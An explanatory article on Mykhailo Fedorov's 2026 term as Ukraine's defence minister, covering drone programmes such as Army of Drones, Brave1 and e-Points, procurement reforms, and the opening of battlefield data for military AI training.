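# Mykhailo Fedorov's 2026 term as Ukraine's defence minister: drones and military AI

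## What Fedorov built at the digital ministry, 2019 to January 2026

Mykhailo Fedorov is a Ukrainian politician who became defence minister on 14 January 2026, nearly four years into Russia's full-scale invasion. President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed him in mid-July 2026, and Yevhen Khmara has held the post since 19 August. Fedorov had made his name as head of a civilian ministry that came to run some of the country's main drone programmes.

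Fedorov became the first head of Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation on 29 August 2019, with the rank of deputy prime minister, according to Ukrinform's *Parliament appoints Fedorov as Ukraine's defense minister*. The ministry, which Ukrainians call Mintsyfra for short, worked to put government services online. Its best-known product is Diia, a digital-government service. Digital State UA, a government news site, has reported that Diia has 23 million users.

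After the invasion of February 2022, Fedorov turned to military supply, starting with communications. Reuters, in Dysa and Harmash's *Ukraine's new defence minister vows army reform and innovation*, credits him with helping to get Starlink satellite-internet terminals to the front. He then turned to drones, largely because the army's own system had left a gap. *Game of drones* (2025), an analysis by the Warsaw research centre OSW, describes drone units that were badly underfunded early in the war while volunteers raised money to equip them. According to StateWatch (2026), there was also no legislation defining how the state should produce, buy and supply drones until the cabinet adopted resolution No. 256 in March 2023, and before then manufacturers could not expand or reinvest their profits.

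The digital ministry could raise money, build software and press for new market rules, but it did not control the main defence budget. The General Staff still commanded the forces, and the Defence Ministry and the State Special Communications Service, a government agency for secure communications, signed contracts for drones.

### Army of Drones

The Army of Drones started as a fundraising campaign. Zelensky's donation platform UNITED24, the General Staff and the digital ministry announced it on 1 July 2022 as a programme to buy, maintain and replace drones and to train pilots (UNITED24, *Ukraine Raises an Army of Drones*, 2022). Donations went to the Defence Ministry's account, and the organisers agreed purchases with the military (TechUkraine, *Ukraine Launched The Army Of Drones Project*, 2022). People could also donate their own drones.

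The early numbers were small by today's standards. Three months into the programme, Babel reported a plan to buy 986 drones for UAH 1.9 billion, a mix of military reconnaissance aircraft and consumer camera drones. (A billion hryvnias was worth about $24 million at the 2025 exchange rate.) By May 2023, UNITED24 (2023) counted 3,839 drones under contract, 2,124 of them delivered, and 10,000 trained operators. The programme aimed to create 60 strike units.

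State money then replaced donations as the main source of drone funding. In Ukrinform's *More than 300 thousand UAVs contracted last year under 'Army of Drones'*, Fedorov put the 2023 drone budget at UAH 40 billion and the year's contracts at more than 300,000 drones, nine in ten of them Ukrainian-made. The steepest rise was in FPV drones, which are small, cheap and flown by a pilot watching live video from an onboard camera. The state bought 500 attack FPV drones in 2022 and about 100,000 in 2023.

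Mintsyfra itself contributed mostly by changing the rules for drone makers. According to the Odessa Journal, the ministry claimed to have simplified the approval of new models, removed VAT and customs duty on parts, and raised the permitted profit margin from 1% to 25%. The higher margin probably mattered most, since a company limited to 1% profit cannot pay for a second production line. *Tech champion Mykhailo Fedorov named new defence minister of Ukraine* (Lunden and Macaulay, 2026) puts the number of Ukrainian drone makers at more than 200 by 2025, up from a handful before the invasion. OSW notes that many of them still depended on China for motors, batteries and electronics.

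Much of the drone buying happened outside the digital ministry. The State Special Communications Service received UAH 30 billion for drones in 2023. Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau, NABU, alleges that a department head there steered orders at inflated prices to firms chosen in advance. NABU's *Corruption in defense sector* describes the case. According to its *UAH 254M drone procurement scheme*, investigators later raised their estimate of the loss from UAH 90 million to UAH 254 million. The suspects were officials of the communications service and people from private companies.

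By the end of 2025 the Army of Drones was hard to distinguish from ordinary defence procurement. The Defence Ministry's Defence Procurement Agency had signed contracts with 76 drone manufacturers over two years, and Ukrainian makers had received UAH 104.2 billion, according to the ministry's *In 2024–2025, the Ministry of Defence allocated UAH 104.2 billion*. OSW expected Ukraine to produce more than 4.5 million drones in 2025, about double the 2024 figure.

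### Brave1

Brave1, a state defence-technology cluster, gives small companies with untested prototypes grants, testing and access to military users. Such companies gain little from bulk drone purchases. The cluster opened on 26 April 2023. Ukraine's Ministry of Economy lists its six founders as itself, the ministries of defence, digital transformation and strategic industries, the General Staff, and the National Security and Defence Council. The six formally shared Brave1, but its base was an innovation fund inside the digital transformation ministry, as Militarnyi's *Ukraine to Launch BRAVE1 Cluster for Defense Tech Development* reported.

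The state budget paid for the grants. After two years Brave1 had awarded over 540 of them, worth UAH 2.2 billion, and the 2025 budget set aside another UAH 2.9 billion, according to Ukrinform's *Brave1 Market, a marketplace of the latest technologies for the Ukrainian military*. In January 2026 Fedorov reported newer totals to the Verkhovna Rada, Ukraine's parliament: over 2,350 companies, more than 4,900 "solutions" (products and prototypes), and over 730 grants worth more than UAH 2.6 billion, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Mykhailo Fedorov appointed as Ukraine’s new Minister of Defence*. The average grant was roughly UAH 3.6 million, or about $85,000, which is seed money. The grant total had grown by only about UAH 400 million since the two-year mark, far less than the 2025 allocation. Either the money was awarded slowly or the two counts cover different things.

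Drone swarms were among Brave1's priorities, and Fedorov's ambitions for autonomy, the share of a weapon's work that software does without a human operator, went well beyond what the hardware could do. Lunden and Macaulay cite a presentation he led in October 2025 that set the goal of a front line held by robots instead of people. OSW, more cautious in its assessment that month, reported that Ukrainian designers had software that could recognise a target and steer a drone through the last few hundred metres, where Russian jamming cuts the pilot's signal. The software often failed because of poor camera images and needed more work before wide use, and a person still decided whether to strike.

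In April 2025 the cluster added Brave1 Market, an online catalogue of more than 1,000 products. A unit could look up a drone, contact the maker and pay from its own budget. From August, units could also use points to buy products.

### e-Points

The e-Points scheme, officially "Army of Drones Bonus", began as a pilot in August 2024. Brave1's head, Andrii Hrytseniuk, summed it up for The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026): "The more you destroy, the more you receive." A cabinet resolution of July 2025, which dev.ua's *e-points 2.0* sets out, moved the scheme onto Brave1 Market. From August it worked like this:

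1. A drone crew strikes a target and films it. Crews generally need two recordings, one from the attacking drone and one from a second drone watching the hit.
2. The unit uploads the footage to Delta, the military's battlefield information system, which gives units a shared picture of where the enemy is and what is happening around them.
3. Brave1's reviewers check the footage and credit the unit with points.
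4. An authorised member of the unit logs in to Brave1 Market through Delta, chooses equipment and says where to deliver it.
5. The order passes to DOT-Chain Defence, the Defence Procurement Agency's ordering system. The agency signs the contract and pays, and the manufacturer delivers straight to the unit.

The digital ministry and Brave1 handled every step up to the order, and the Defence Procurement Agency handled every step after it, according to *How the military can obtain equipment through DOT-Chain Defence*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Units received whatever they earned in addition to their central supplies.

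Units earned 6 points for killing a soldier, 20 for damaging a tank and 40 for destroying one, according to values published in April 2025 by UNITED24 Media, a government-run outlet. They could exchange 43 points for a Vampire, a heavy bomber drone that carries a 15-kilogram warhead. A unit could therefore get a Vampire by destroying one tank and killing one soldier, or by killing eight soldiers.

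The values later changed. A New York Times report from October 2025, republished in India by DT Next as *Gamifying the war*, lists 12 points for a kill, 25 for killing a drone pilot and 120 for capturing a soldier alive with a drone's help. At the April price, the points for killing four infantrymen would then have been enough for a Vampire. Published tables do not always agree. In August 2025 the trade site DroneXL (2025) listed a tank at only 8 points. The military argued over the scale at monthly briefings that the commander-in-chief, General Oleksandr Syrskyi, held with leading drone commanders, and the cabinet then approved it.

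Most of the money came through the Defence Ministry. In September 2025 the cabinet gave it about UAH 2 billion more for the scheme, left over from a tax on soldiers' pay, as the ministry's *Government allocates over UAH 2 billion to Ministry of Defence* explains. Orders grew fast, and by 29 January 2026 units had used points to order 240,000 drones in six months, of which manufacturers had delivered more than 160,000, according to ArmyInform's *Troops Have Ordered 240,000 Drones Using Combat Points Through Brave1 Market* (2026). The backlog of up to 80,000 equals about two months of average orders, which is hard to reconcile with the ten-day delivery time officials quoted. Orders may have jumped shortly before the count, or the ten days may have covered only completed orders.

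For 2025 as a whole, Fedorov claimed nearly 820,000 targets hit and more than 240,000 Russian soldiers "eliminated", according to ArmyInform's *Nearly 820,000 Targets Hit and 240,000 Russians Eliminated* (2026). A hit may only damage its target, and "eliminated" seems to include the wounded. Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program* used the word for 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025, but in The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’*, officials had described those soldiers as killed or wounded. Video evidence still makes these figures more reliable than most wartime claims.

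Soldiers and volunteers had many complaints, starting with crews choosing targets for their points. When killing an infantryman earned 3 points, some teams chased armoured vehicles while Russian infantry closed in on Ukrainian positions, according to *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025). The designers responded by raising the value of infantry to 6 points and then to 12. An officer, Oleksandr Karpiuk, objected that a skilled drone operator, a far greater threat, was worth only 3.2 points. By October the published figure was 25. The designers also extended points to reconnaissance and to deliveries by ground robots, unmanned vehicles that a person usually steers remotely.

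Vitaliy Deynega, who founded the military charity Come Back Alive, argued in a column summarised in dev.ua's *With the weight of ePoints* that point values were setting priorities in place of commanders, since nobody earns points for keeping Pokrovsk from being outflanked. His argument is the stronger one, and a new points table can't fix the problem. Holding a town takes many units many weeks, and no pair of videos can prove who did it.

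Deciding who gets credit for a hit also caused problems. Several crews, or a crew and an artillery battery, may fire at the same man, and a drone that strikes 15 kilometres behind the line often has no second drone near enough to film the result. In dev.ua's *It reminds me of football in the yard*, soldiers who answered a post by Fedorov in August 2025 described units that shared less information and friendly drones that collided over the same target. Fedorov said that experts in Kyiv settle claims from time stamps and footage, and he valued the data this strict checking produced. Colonel Yurii Fedorenko, who commands the Achilles drone unit and benefited from the scheme, blamed selfish commanders and called them a minority. He may be right that they are few, but a scheme that rewards individual hits encourages them to be selfish.

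The system also favours units that are already strong, because a unit needs drones to earn more of them. A pilot in the 152nd Brigade compared it to football's Premier League, where a team without the starting kit never catches up. In May 2025 Magyar's Birds, the best-known drone brigade, earned more than 25,000 points and exchanged them for 600 Vampires. The scheme's defenders replied that this was the purpose. Writing for the government's side in *How Ukraine Turned a Point-Based Rewards System Into an Effective Model*, Kabachynskyi argued that equal shares could no longer meet demand. He added that half of the top ten units in early 2025 were almost unknown to the public, so points reached good crews who weren't famous enough to raise donations. The argument holds only if every unit starts with a decent minimum. In January 2026 Fedorov told the Verkhovna Rada that brigades were short of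 drones and that he would guarantee them a basic supply.

The scoring of deaths troubled some of the people doing it. A drone commander with the call sign Stun told the New York Times that it was a brutal game, "human lives turned into points". Fedorov replied, in DroneXL (2025), that after almost four years of war he felt hardly any emotion about it: "It is like technical work." He added that an enemy whom nobody stops will kill Ukrainian soldiers and then civilians. That argument defends killing in a defensive war, which few of his critics disputed. He had a weaker argument for attaching a shop to the scoring, which was that anything that motivates the troops deserves support. In the scheme's favour, its table gave ten times as many points for capturing a soldier as for killing one.

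### Drone Line

The government also used a ranking of units by confirmed hits to choose which ones to enlarge. The Drone Line, which began in February 2025, brought together five of the strongest: Magyar's Birds, Achilles, Rarog, K-2 and Phoenix. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *The Drone Line* (2025), the organisers picked candidates from the e-Points ranking in Delta, where Phoenix ranked surprisingly high, and some of the commanders they approached refused.

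Each unit was to stay on one stretch of front, behind weaker infantry brigades, so that its pilots learned the terrain and its jamming crews learned the local frequencies. Russian attacks tend to break through where a strong brigade has a weak neighbour. The drones were meant to cover that weakness by creating a belt 10 to 15 kilometres deep in which Russian forces could not move safely. Until then, most Russian infantry losses had occurred within 5 kilometres of the line.

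Reuters called Fedorov instrumental in creating the project, but he was one of several people behind it. According to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Launches ‘Drone Line’ Doctrine to Strengthen Frontline Defense*, Zelensky initiated it and the commander of the Ground Forces, Mykhailo Drapatyi, took charge, with a support team from his own staff, the Defence Ministry and Mintsyfra. It was the third attempt. Accounts differ on why the second, in 2024, failed. OSW writes that Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, first head of the Unmanned Systems Forces (the military's new drone branch), proposed it and that Syrskyi blocked him. A source in the defence leadership told Ukrainska Pravda that Sukharevskyi's own branch turned it down because it preferred targets deeper in the Russian rear. In both accounts, Sukharevskyi and Syrskyi got on badly.

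The Defence Ministry provided the money, which Militarnyi put at an extra UAH 4.6 billion at the launch. The commander of Phoenix remembered the figures as UAH 4 billion for each regiment and 6 billion for Magyar's Birds, but was not sure. Other formations were left worse off. K-2 had developed within the 54th Brigade, and when it left, the brigade's infantry found its positions much harder to hold.

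In mid-2025 the Drone Line became part of the Unmanned Systems Forces under a new commander, Robert Brovdi, the founder of Magyar's Birds. By January 2026 two of the original regiments, Achilles and Rarog, had become brigades, and four of the original five units were among the ten highest scorers of 2025. An organiser had told Ukrainska Pravda that the minimum objective was to stop the Russian advance completely, but on the day Fedorov became defence minister, Reuters reported that Russian forces were still advancing slowly in Donetsk region.

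## The January 2026 appointment and the plan he brought

Fedorov moved to the Defence Ministry in a reshuffle that began with a corruption scandal. Harmash and Dysa (2026) report in *Ukraine’s new defence minister vows innovation on battlefield* that in November 2025 anti-corruption agencies uncovered a scheme to skim $100 million from the state nuclear energy company. Andriy Yermak, the powerful head of the president's office, resigned that month.

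On 2 January 2026 Zelensky gave Yermak's job to Kyrylo Budanov, the head of military intelligence, and in his evening address proposed Fedorov as defence minister. Denys Shmyhal, a former prime minister who had run the Defence Ministry for about five months, was to become energy minister. Zelensky also removed Vasyl Maliuk as head of the SBU, Ukraine's security service. Novaya Gazeta Europe reported that he chose Yevhen Khmara, who had led the SBU's Alpha special forces unit, as acting head. Six months later Khmara replaced Fedorov, at first as acting defence minister.

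Zelensky publicly explained the appointment by saying that Russia's one big advantage was the scale of its strikes and assaults, and that Ukraine had to answer with technology and new tactics. He wanted the army ready in case diplomacy failed. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that Fedorov was also a candidate for Yermak's post, but that the Defence Ministry needed him more after repeated corruption scandals.

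Chatham House's *Zelenskyy’s reshuffle aims to neutralize political rivals, restore trust* (2026), published on 9 January, looks at the president's own interests. Budanov was among the three most trusted public figures in the country, and one survey showed him beating Zelensky in a hypothetical runoff. Inside the administration he was less of a threat, and he would share the blame if peace talks went badly. This explains Budanov's appointment much better than Fedorov's, because Fedorov had worked for Zelensky since the 2019 election campaign. Chatham House gives an industrial motive for Fedorov's appointment. Ukraine wanted to make more of its own weapons, depend less on slow Western deliveries and become a useful partner for a rearming Europe.

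Ukrainian experts disagreed about whether he would succeed. Rzheutska (2026), in *Ukraine's new defense minister Fedorov eyes army tech reform*, quotes the political scientist Ihor Reiterovych, who thought Fedorov could change the ministry quickly because he owed nothing to its internal factions. Oleksandr Hara of the Center for Defense Strategies thought he was more useful in his existing post. Many of the arms makers' problems, such as the limits on exports, were outside the defence minister's powers. Tetiana Nikolayenko of the ministry's public anti-corruption council said that routine problems, such as rotten canned food or a batch of faulty mines, could ruin a minister even if his performance figures were excellent.

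Volodymyr Ariev, an opposition deputy, had raised much the same worry with Fedorov in person on 12 January, when parliament's digital committee discussed his resignation from Mintsyfra. According to the Verkhovna Rada's transcript, *Стенограма засідання Комітету Верховної Ради України з питань цифрової трансформації* (2026), Ariev warned that the Defence Ministry could "simply eat" him. He said that officials who buy 155 mm artillery shells pick the cheapest offer because investigators may open a criminal case over a higher price. A cheap shell, he said, may be accurate only to 10 or 15 kilometres, so the gun has to move dangerously close to its target.

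Fedorov replied that he had spent 90% of his time on the war since 2022 and understood the ministry better than earlier ministers had when they took office. He put off discussing the shells until a closed meeting with Ariev's party. The complaint about them was a good one, and Fedorov later made a similar one. The defence publisher Janes reported him as saying that older shells lacked the range for guns to fire from outside the zones where drones target them, and that Ukraine needed shells that reach at least 30 kilometres.

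### The votes of 13 and 14 January

Parliament dismissed Fedorov from the digital ministry on 13 January with 270 votes. Sixteen came from Batkivshchyna, Yuliia Tymoshenko's opposition party, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Rada dismisses Fedorov from his post as first dpty PM* (2026). Shmyhal then received only 210 of the 226 votes he needed to become energy minister. Tymoshenko had told the chamber that her party would vote for dismissals and against all appointments, and other opposition speakers blamed Shmyhal for the state of the power grid.

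David Arakhamia, who leads the president's party in parliament, then proposed moving straight to the defence appointment. The motion failed with 206 votes, and the speaker adjourned until the next day, leaving Ukraine without a defence minister for almost a day. Novaya Gazeta Europe reported this as a failed vote on Fedorov himself. The Verkhovna Rada's official record, *Стенограма пленарного засідання 13 січня 2026 року* (2026), shows that deputies voted on the order of business and never on his candidacy that day, although the result suggested that he didn't have enough support to be appointed.

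Ukraine's parliament appointed Fedorov defence minister on 14 January 2026 with 277 votes. Nine deputies abstained and none voted against, according to hromadske's *Mykhailo Fedorov appointed defense minister*. Mazurenko, in *Ukrainian parliament appoints Mykhailo Fedorov as new defence minister*, counts 17 members of the president's party who abstained or did not vote, along with some from Batkivshchyna and the opposition party Holos. At 34, Fedorov was the youngest defence minister in Ukraine's history and the sixth under Zelensky.

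### What he told parliament

Most of Fedorov's speech to parliament, recorded in full in the Verkhovna Rada's *Стенограма пленарного засідання 14 січня 2026 року* (2026), was about organisation. He complained of a "paper army", Soviet habits, too much bureaucracy and supply failures at the front, and argued that nobody can fight with new technology inside an old structure.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence summarised his programme as four priorities: army reform, better infrastructure at the front, an end to corruption risks, and a new institutional culture of leadership and trust. Fedorov wanted to build that culture by promoting commanders on their measured results, an approach close to the logic of e-Points. A strong platoon commander would get a company, then a battalion, and eventually a corps, while people who could not deliver would leave.

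He also promised to overhaul training and to audit the ministry, the armed forces and the territorial recruitment centres, the deeply unpopular offices that handle the draft. He said that when he took office the ministry had UAH 300 billion (about $6.9 billion) less than the year before, that two million Ukrainians were wanted for draft evasion, and that 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave.

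Many deputies cared more about soldiers' pay, which the government had not raised in line with inflation since the invasion. Iryna Friz of the opposition asked him to guarantee an increase and name a date. Fedorov refused to do either before the audit, saying he did not want to be a populist. Mykhailo Tsymbaliuk of Batkivshchyna said Ukraine should be an army "where the soldier comes first" instead of a state in a smartphone, the slogan of Fedorov's digital reforms.

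Fedorov said that about 400 Ukrainian units worked with drones and that the top 50 made 70% of the hits. An average unit in the top 50 therefore made about 16 times as many hits as an average unit outside it. Skill and supply each explain some of the gap. He told deputies that a limited group of units was receiving 80% of the supply. One of his first decisions would be to guarantee every brigade, including those in the Territorial Defence Forces, a minimum number of drones so that commanders could plan months ahead.

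Oleksandr Kovalchuk, a deputy from the president's party, asked what Fedorov would do about Russian drones that struck much deeper than Ukrainian ones. Fedorov called this one of his most urgent priorities. He said Ukraine needed its own equivalents of the Molniya, a cheap Russian winged attack drone, and many more long-range drones controlled by fibre-optic cable, which are immune to radio jamming. Zelensky's wartime command council had already approved this change. Fedorov also wanted domestic air-defence systems and a laser-guided artillery shell, and backed creating a military cyber force.

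Fedorov spent only a few sentences on AI. He called it an ally of Ukraine that was already in use at the front, and said the country was moving towards full autonomy on the battlefield, from machine vision and data analysis to drone swarms. He wanted Ukraine to be the first country able to predict and neutralise enemy attacks with AI. He gave no budget, deadline or named project for any of this, though he said there was much he could not discuss in public. None of the five deputies who questioned him asked about AI. His concrete promises that day concerned drone supply, audits and personnel, and none depended on advances in AI.

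### The first targets

Fedorov also said in the speech that Zelensky had tasked him with stopping Russia in the air, stopping its advance on the ground, and stepping up cyberattacks and other unconventional strikes against Russia and its economy, until the war did Russia more harm than Moscow could bear. Over the next six weeks he set numerical targets for this work.

The best-known one came on 20 January, when Fedorov told journalists that Ukraine should kill 50,000 Russian soldiers a month, up from a video-confirmed 35,000 in December, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Strategic goal is to eliminate 50,000 Russian soldiers per month* (2026). He may not have meant only the dead. *Ukraine aims to inflict up to 50,000 casualties on Russia per month* (Protz, 2026) quotes him as saying "killed", but its headline uses "casualties", which normally includes the wounded. In parliament a week earlier,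 Fedorov had said only that Russia "lost" 35,000. That figure is also hard to reconcile with the e-Points total for 2025, which averages 20,000 a month. Either December's losses were exceptionally high or the two counts cover different units.

At the same briefing he called management his first priority, ahead of the losses. He said the Defence Ministry should exercise civilian oversight, set tasks and coordinate the people carrying them out, as well as buy and deliver supplies. Three days later he announced Mission Control, a digital system meant to connect all drone operations to a central command centre. According to OSW, each crew would enter its drone type, launch site, route, target and mission, and a similar system for artillery would follow.

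On 24 February he presented the fuller version, in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *War Plan*. Fedorov called the strategy "Air–Land–Economy", and it had these goals:

- In the air, Ukraine would detect every threat in real time and intercept at least 95% of missiles and drones.
- On land, Russia would lose more than 200 soldiers killed for each square kilometre it took. The current figure for Donetsk region was 156.
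- Against the economy, Ukraine and its partners would go after Russian oil income, above all the "shadow fleet" of tankers that carries the oil around sanctions. Ukraine was also preparing a strategy to make Russia's 2026 budget deficit its largest ever.

The ministry described 200 deaths per square kilometre as the point at which further advance becomes impossible, but gave no reasoning for that threshold. Even if both land targets were met, with Russia losing 50,000 soldiers a month at a rate of 200 per square kilometre, it would still be taking 250 square kilometres a month. The rate measures how many soldiers an attacker loses for the ground it takes, and an army willing to accept those losses can keep advancing.

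Fedorov controlled only part of what the plan required. The oil goal depended on foreign governments and their sanctions. The land goal depended on the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, who directed the fighting. Within minutes of Fedorov's oath, Mariana Bezuhla, a member of parliament and persistent critic of Syrskyi, had argued that Fedorov's reforms were impossible while Syrskyi stayed. Later in the session, 56 members backed her motion to summon Syrskyi to parliament, far too few to pass it. AI does not appear in the published plan, which relies on better use of the battlefield data that e-Points collects.

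### Borniakov at the digital ministry

In an order of 14 January, the government appointed Oleksandr Borniakov, one of Fedorov's deputies, acting minister of digital transformation. He had been at the ministry since it opened. Muravskyi's *Ukrainian government appoints acting minister of digital transformation* describes him as a software entrepreneur from Odesa's business and political circles who had founded the IT company SoftTechnics in 2007 and sat on the city and regional councils. At the ministry he was responsible for Diia.City, a special legal and tax regime for technology companies, and for a programme that lets foreigners run a Ukrainian business remotely.

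The state's civilian AI work stayed with Borniakov, who wanted Ukraine to be among the world's top three countries in the use of AI by 2030. His plan relied on computing infrastructure, a Ukrainian large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) and AI services for citizens. Fedorov had told the digital committee that the ministry's new Nvidia processors would run military projects as well as civilian ones.

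Fedorov had named Borniakov as the stand-in at that hearing, but said he would not choose a permanent successor. He told deputies that he did not see Mintsyfra as a child for whom he had to appoint a father, and that he could not run two ministries. Kira Rudyk, a member of the committee, asked which programmes might not survive his departure. Fedorov named Brave1's grants to developers, but played down the risk, saying that as defence minister he could fund the kind of innovation the Defence Ministry had neglected. He said the grants so far totalled almost UAH 4 billion. Two days later the Defence Ministry published a figure of UAH 2.6 billion, so the higher number may include money that Brave1 had not yet awarded.

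Brave1 tied the two ministries together, because Mintsyfra handled the grants while the Defence Ministry held most of the money for buying the companies' products. In dev.ua's *I wouldn’t call it influence, but strategic synergy*, Borniakov addresses whether Fedorov still ran his old ministry. He says he made his own decisions on staff and new Diia services, but that Brave1 was a joint project, so two ministries now had to coordinate work that a single team used to do. His claim to independence is believable for Diia, but he had less freedom on Brave1, because his former boss now controlled the main customer.

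Borniakov was still acting minister when he left on 16 July, six months later. There is no known public explanation of why parliament never confirmed him. Confirmation would have required a formal nomination and 226 votes, and the government had just seen how hard those votes could be to get, so it may have been easier to leave him as acting minister. This is a guess, and it explains the lack of a confirmation in January better than in the months that followed.

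KP.UA's *Борняков повідомив про завершення своєї семирічної роботи у Мінцифри* reports Borniakov's farewell post, in which he listed 34 new services in the Diia app and 13 new public-service centres. About 1,400 schools had also joined the ministry's education platform, Mriia. He had not finished the move to what he called an "agentic state", in which AI agents handle services for citizens, and he said he would keep working in defence innovation. The same day, parliament put Oksana Ferchuk, who had been Fedorov's deputy for digital affairs at the Defence Ministry, in charge of the digital ministry.

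## Drones and AI at the Defence Ministry, January to July 2026

Fedorov took several colleagues with him to the Defence Ministry. Ivan Turchak, who had held the digital ministry's top civil-service post of state secretary, took the same job there, according to UNN's *Cabinet of Ministers carried out personnel reshuffles in the Ministry of Energy*. The cabinet had already dismissed five deputy defence ministers, though some of them stayed on the ministry's team. Two of the digital ministry's AI managers, Danylo Tsvok and Dmytro Ovcharenko, moved to run a new military AI centre. Serhii Sternenko, an activist known for raising money for drones, advised the minister until Fedorov left.

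The budget mattered more than the staff, because Fedorov now ran the ministry that had paid for the schemes he designed at Mintsyfra.

### e-Points and the drone budget

The points scheme expanded first. In January Fedorov announced that snipers and army aviation would soon earn points, followed by frontline infantry, dev.ua reported. By late April the scheme covered snipers, aviation and the mobile groups that shoot down Shaheds, the long-range attack drones Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. About 95% of drone units had joined, according to Censor.NET's *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026). Units could soon spend points on parts such as optics, controllers and power supplies as well as whole drones, Thomas reported in *Ukraine expands e-Points defence procurement system* (2026). That helps crews who repair or rebuild their own equipment.

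In the first four months of 2026, units used points to order UAH 14 billion worth of equipment and received more than 181,000 items, according to the ministry's *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment were supplied* (2026). Manufacturers had needed six months to deliver the previous 160,000. Deliveries sped up, although the newer count includes ground robots and jammers as well as drones.

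In May units earned 914,101 points, Janes reported. The top scorer was Alpha, the SBU unit that Khmara had once led, with 101,074, followed by Magyar's Birds with 66,718. Magyar's Birds had earned just over 25,000 in May 2025, but the points for killing a soldier had doubled since then, so the rise in its score overstates the increase in its hits.

In March Fedorov applied the same data to the main drone budget. Interfax-Ukraine's *Fedorov signs order on new approach to defense procurement of UAVs* (2026) gives his account of the order. The General Staff would describe the equipment units needed without naming a model or manufacturer. A rating system using data from e-Points, Delta and other military software would then pick the models. Proven designs would get 80% of the money and new designs that needed combat testing 20%. Fedorov said this would rid the army of a "zoo" of drones that didn't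 work.

The ministry later described a less automatic process in *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026). The software ranks the drones, and the General Staff then uses the ranking and the units' requests to decide which ones to buy and how many. Leaving the decision to officers is probably wise, because a mediocre drone flown by an elite brigade can outscore a better one flown by beginners.

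The Defence Procurement Agency signed drone contracts worth UAH 333.6 billion (about $7.4 billion) in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. FPV drones made up the largest share. Even at the pace of early 2026, units' e-Points purchases would have come to only 6 or 7% of that sum. By then, the data the scheme collected mattered more than the equipment it supplied.

Two other changes dealt with problems Fedorov had discussed with parliament. The ministry began adjusting the value of contracts for fibre-optic drones, because the world price of optical fibre was rising fast and manufacturers might otherwise have stopped deliveries. Ariev had also warned in January that officials bought short-range shells because they were cheapest. The ministry held a competition for longer-range 155 mm shells and reported savings of more than 16%.

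Competition played a much smaller part in drone buying. The agency's first FPV tenders based on technical specifications were worth UAH 3.3 billion, according to the ministry's *MoD’s Defence Procurement Agency has announced first FPV drone tenders*. That is about 1% of the value of the agency's drone contracts in the first half of 2026.

Ground robots had one of the steepest increases. The ministry has contracted more than 22,000 of them in 2026, almost twice the 2025 total, as Bodnar reports in *Since the start of 2026, the Ministry of Defence has procured* (2026). Part of the aim was to stop sending people on dangerous supply runs. Ground robots carried out more than 23,700 missions in July, 41% more than in June, according to General Staff figures in Censor.NET's *AFU unmanned systems units carried out over 449,000 missions in July* (2026).

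### Baseline supply

Fedorov promised parliament a minimum number of drones for every brigade. dev.ua's *The Ministry of Defense is implementing a guaranteed monthly supply of drones* describes the ministry's plan, explained in early March, to give brigades FPV, reconnaissance, bomber and other drones every month, on top of central supplies and whatever they bought with points. DSnews reported that Fedorov launched the first stage on 30 June, five and a half months after his promise and about two weeks before his dismissal.

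According to Censor.NET's *Defence Ministry launches "Basic Level" project*, the project's first stage covers FPV drones, Mavic camera drones, bombers, fixed-wing reconnaissance drones and light "middle-strike" drones, which hit targets well behind the front. Units choose models through the DOT-Chain ordering system. If a type is out of stock, they receive a similar one. Manufacturers get a 6-to-12-month demand forecast, which makes it easier to justify a new production line. Deliveries were to start in July.

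The first stage covered only units that were holding a sector of the front and actively fighting, so the scheme was narrower than the promise. That was a sensible place to start while drones were still scarce. The ministry's announcements didn't include the number of drones per brigade or a separate budget, so outsiders can't judge whether the minimum is generous. According to the government newspaper Uriadovyi Kurier, DOT-Chain had delivered more than 1.5 million drones and other items worth over UAH 100 billion by November, but those totals cover far more than baseline supply.

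24 Kanal reported on 31 July that frontline brigades were still short of drones. РБК-Україна's *ЗСУ почали отримувати важкі middle strike дрони* (2026) reports that in August the ministry added ground robots and heavier middle-strike drones, in quantities that depend on how intense the fighting is. For almost all of Fedorov's term, therefore, e-Points continued to favour strong units while weaker brigades had no guaranteed minimum.

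### Battlefield data and AI

Developers train software to recognise a tank or a drone using pictures in which people have marked and named the objects. Ukraine has millions of these pictures from the war, and much of Fedorov's AI policy consisted of letting developers use them.

The Brave1 Dataroom opened to companies in January. It is a secure online workspace that runs on software from Palantir, an American data-analysis company, and holds ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets. Developers use it to train interceptor drones to find and hit Shaheds. Syrskyi said that month that Russia could build more than 400 Shahed-type drones a day and planned to reach 1,000. Only Ukrainian companies could apply to use the Dataroom, and they had to pass a security check, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Launches Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir to Train AI Models*. *Ukraine feeds sensitive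 military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) attributes the restriction mainly to the sensitivity of the data.

More than 100 companies had access to the Brave1 Dataroom by June, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. Fedorov said they were training over 80 models. The ministry also reported that new interceptors were destroying Shaheds autonomously, and that one Brave1 company had automated 95% of the interception process. The 95% figure measures the software's share of the work, not its success rate.

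Avengers Labs is a larger collection, run by the Defence Ministry centre that developed Delta. It has 5 million labelled frames, mostly from Delta, showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. A detection system trained on them processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70% of enemy targets in real time, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. This saves analysts time, but the ministry did not publish a false-alarm rate, which matters as much as the detection rate if the system is used to choose targets.

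Fedorov promised on 21 January to let allies train models on combat data, as UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine to Share Battlefield Data to Allies, Fueling AI-Driven and Defense Systems* reported. In March the cabinet adopted rules that let partners train their models without seeing the underlying databases, according to the ministry's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*. Ukrainian companies got access only in August, after Fedorov had left. They had to show that they had no Russian owners, managers or businesses, were not under sanctions, and did not operate in occupied territory.

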